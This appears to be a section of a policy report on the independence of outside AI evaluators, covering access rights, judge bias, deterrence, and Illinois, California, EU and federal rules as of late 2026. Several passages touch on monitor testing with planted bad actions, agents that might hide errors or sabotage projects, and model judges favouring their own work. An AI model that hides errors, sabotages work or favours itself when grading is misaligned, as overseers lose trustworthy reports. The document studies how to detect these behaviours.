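The product team sees its results only after they are in the log. It can dispute individual verdicts, and the office records both the dispute and the outcome. The chief executive can still release a version that failed, but has to sign an entry that the outside evaluator will read.

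The security team plants bad actions in the agent's logs while the agent is in use, to measure how many the monitor misses. The monitor's alarms go to the security team first, so the product team can't switch the monitor off for being inconvenient.

This design protects the grades from the product team much better than from the board. Everyone except an evaluator paid by an industry fund still depends on the company for a job or contract, and some staff may own its shares.

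### Access, capability and grades nobody can check

Outsiders know less about a system than its developer does, and often can't see what they need. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites reports of developers limiting access and allowing very little time for testing. Organisations that use AI built by others have the same problem. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside supplier for data about its algorithm, and couldn't give the state's auditor complete and timely information.

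The obvious remedy is to give auditors a legal right to see confidential information. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields from organic food to nursing homes and found that every one gave auditors some way to do this. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that "insufficient evidence" be a valid finding, so that a developer can't pass by withholding data. It also recommends that a neutral authority settle disputes over access.

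Giving evaluators more access makes leaks more likely and may bring them closer to the people they are grading. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies with employee-like privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations* reports early disagreements over what these evaluators could publish and raises the concern that such arrangements let the developer control the terms.

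Capable graders are also scarce. If only three or four developers can build a judge good enough to grade a leading model, a pool drawn from different developers will be small and its judges will share many errors. Some will come from competitors, which gain when the graded model scores badly. Hiding which model produced the work reduces this risk, and rechecking rejected work can reveal judges that are too harsh. A weaker judge can still be useful if it has tools to run a program or a reference answer to compare with. But a developer that chooses independent judges gives up some accuracy, and on the hardest tasks that loss could do more harm than the bias would have.

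Models may also recognise their own work despite the blinding, or favour familiar work without recognising it, as judges did in the preference leakage study. Rewriting answers to remove their style helps. This is safer for code, where tests can confirm that nothing important changed, than for essays, where rewriting might remove the faults the judge was supposed to find. The developer can then run the substitute-answer test and exclude any judge that still favours itself.

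Grades with no ground truth are the hardest to check. For example, nobody can use a planted fault to test a grader's prediction of how a model will behave in a situation that hasn't arisen. If a fifth of grades are rechecked and rechecks expose only 5% of the inflated ones, the penalty *L* must be 100 times the gain *g* to deter inflation, and few firms could pay that. Deterrence then does little, and the developer has to rely on removing the grader's ties to the system it grades.

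An evaluator can also break the question into parts that someone can check. It might not be able to say whether an agent would ever sabotage a project, but it can test whether the agent hides errors when a planted instruction invites it to. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that evaluators say openly when no reliable method exists for a question. That is less convenient for a developer than a score, and a rule that requires a passing grade before release would have to specify what happens when evaluators can't give a grade.

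### Proposals and law in late 2026

No US state or EU rule described here stops developers from choosing their own evaluators. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the mandatory audits in Illinois as part of a shift from disclosure to outside verification, and compares it with the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires the auditor's report to name the people who did the audit and describe any conflicts of interest they have. The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on the premises. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

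The penalties in that text fall on the developer, for example if it skips the audit or makes false statements about catastrophic risk. They go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the chance of exposure were one in ten, the expected penalty for a first violation would be at most $100,000, a trivial sum for the large developers the law covers. The text sets no separate penalty for an auditor that inflates its report.

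California has done more to regulate the evaluators. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), signed in September, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO must have no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses. It can accept a market-rate fee from that company, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, including for conflicts of interest. Hiring an IVO is voluntary, but a court can consider an audit done to the agency's standards as evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

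A companion law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors can't evaluate systems they helped build. A company's former employee who had significant responsibility for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it, and can't discuss a job with the company during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules. Removal would end the auditor's business in these audits, which for a specialist firm is a much larger *L* than most fines.

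Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813, the two California laws, requires random rechecks. AB 1405 lets the public report misconduct and the state investigate, so enforcement depends on someone noticing a problem. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, but the final law gives the work to an existing agency. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes an oversight body modelled partly on the PCAOB, which would license evaluators and review their work but not do evaluations itself.

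The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. Developers can sign it voluntarily to meet duties under the AI Act, according to a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. A developer that signs must use qualified external evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence on it. The definition sets no threshold for how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer before the evaluator counts as dependent. The developer can skip external evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

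The Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most evaluations and letting them test the model versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

| Rule or proposal | Is outside evaluation compulsory? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Limit on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
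| Illinois | Yes, every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | The developer | Can't depend on the result |
| California | No | The company | Can't depend on the result, for IVOs |
| EU Code | Yes for developers that sign, with two exceptions | The developer | Evaluator can't be financially dependent on the developer |
| *Key Institutional Considerations* | Yes, for systems that meet risk criteria set by lawmakers | The fund's administrator | Paid from the fund for completed work |

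Other governments are still experimenting. Connecticut's pilot, passed in May 2026, lets the state approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), and Virginia has ordered a study of whether they would be useful. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might attract more evaluators to a field that has too few, but it would also reduce the legal risk of careless work.
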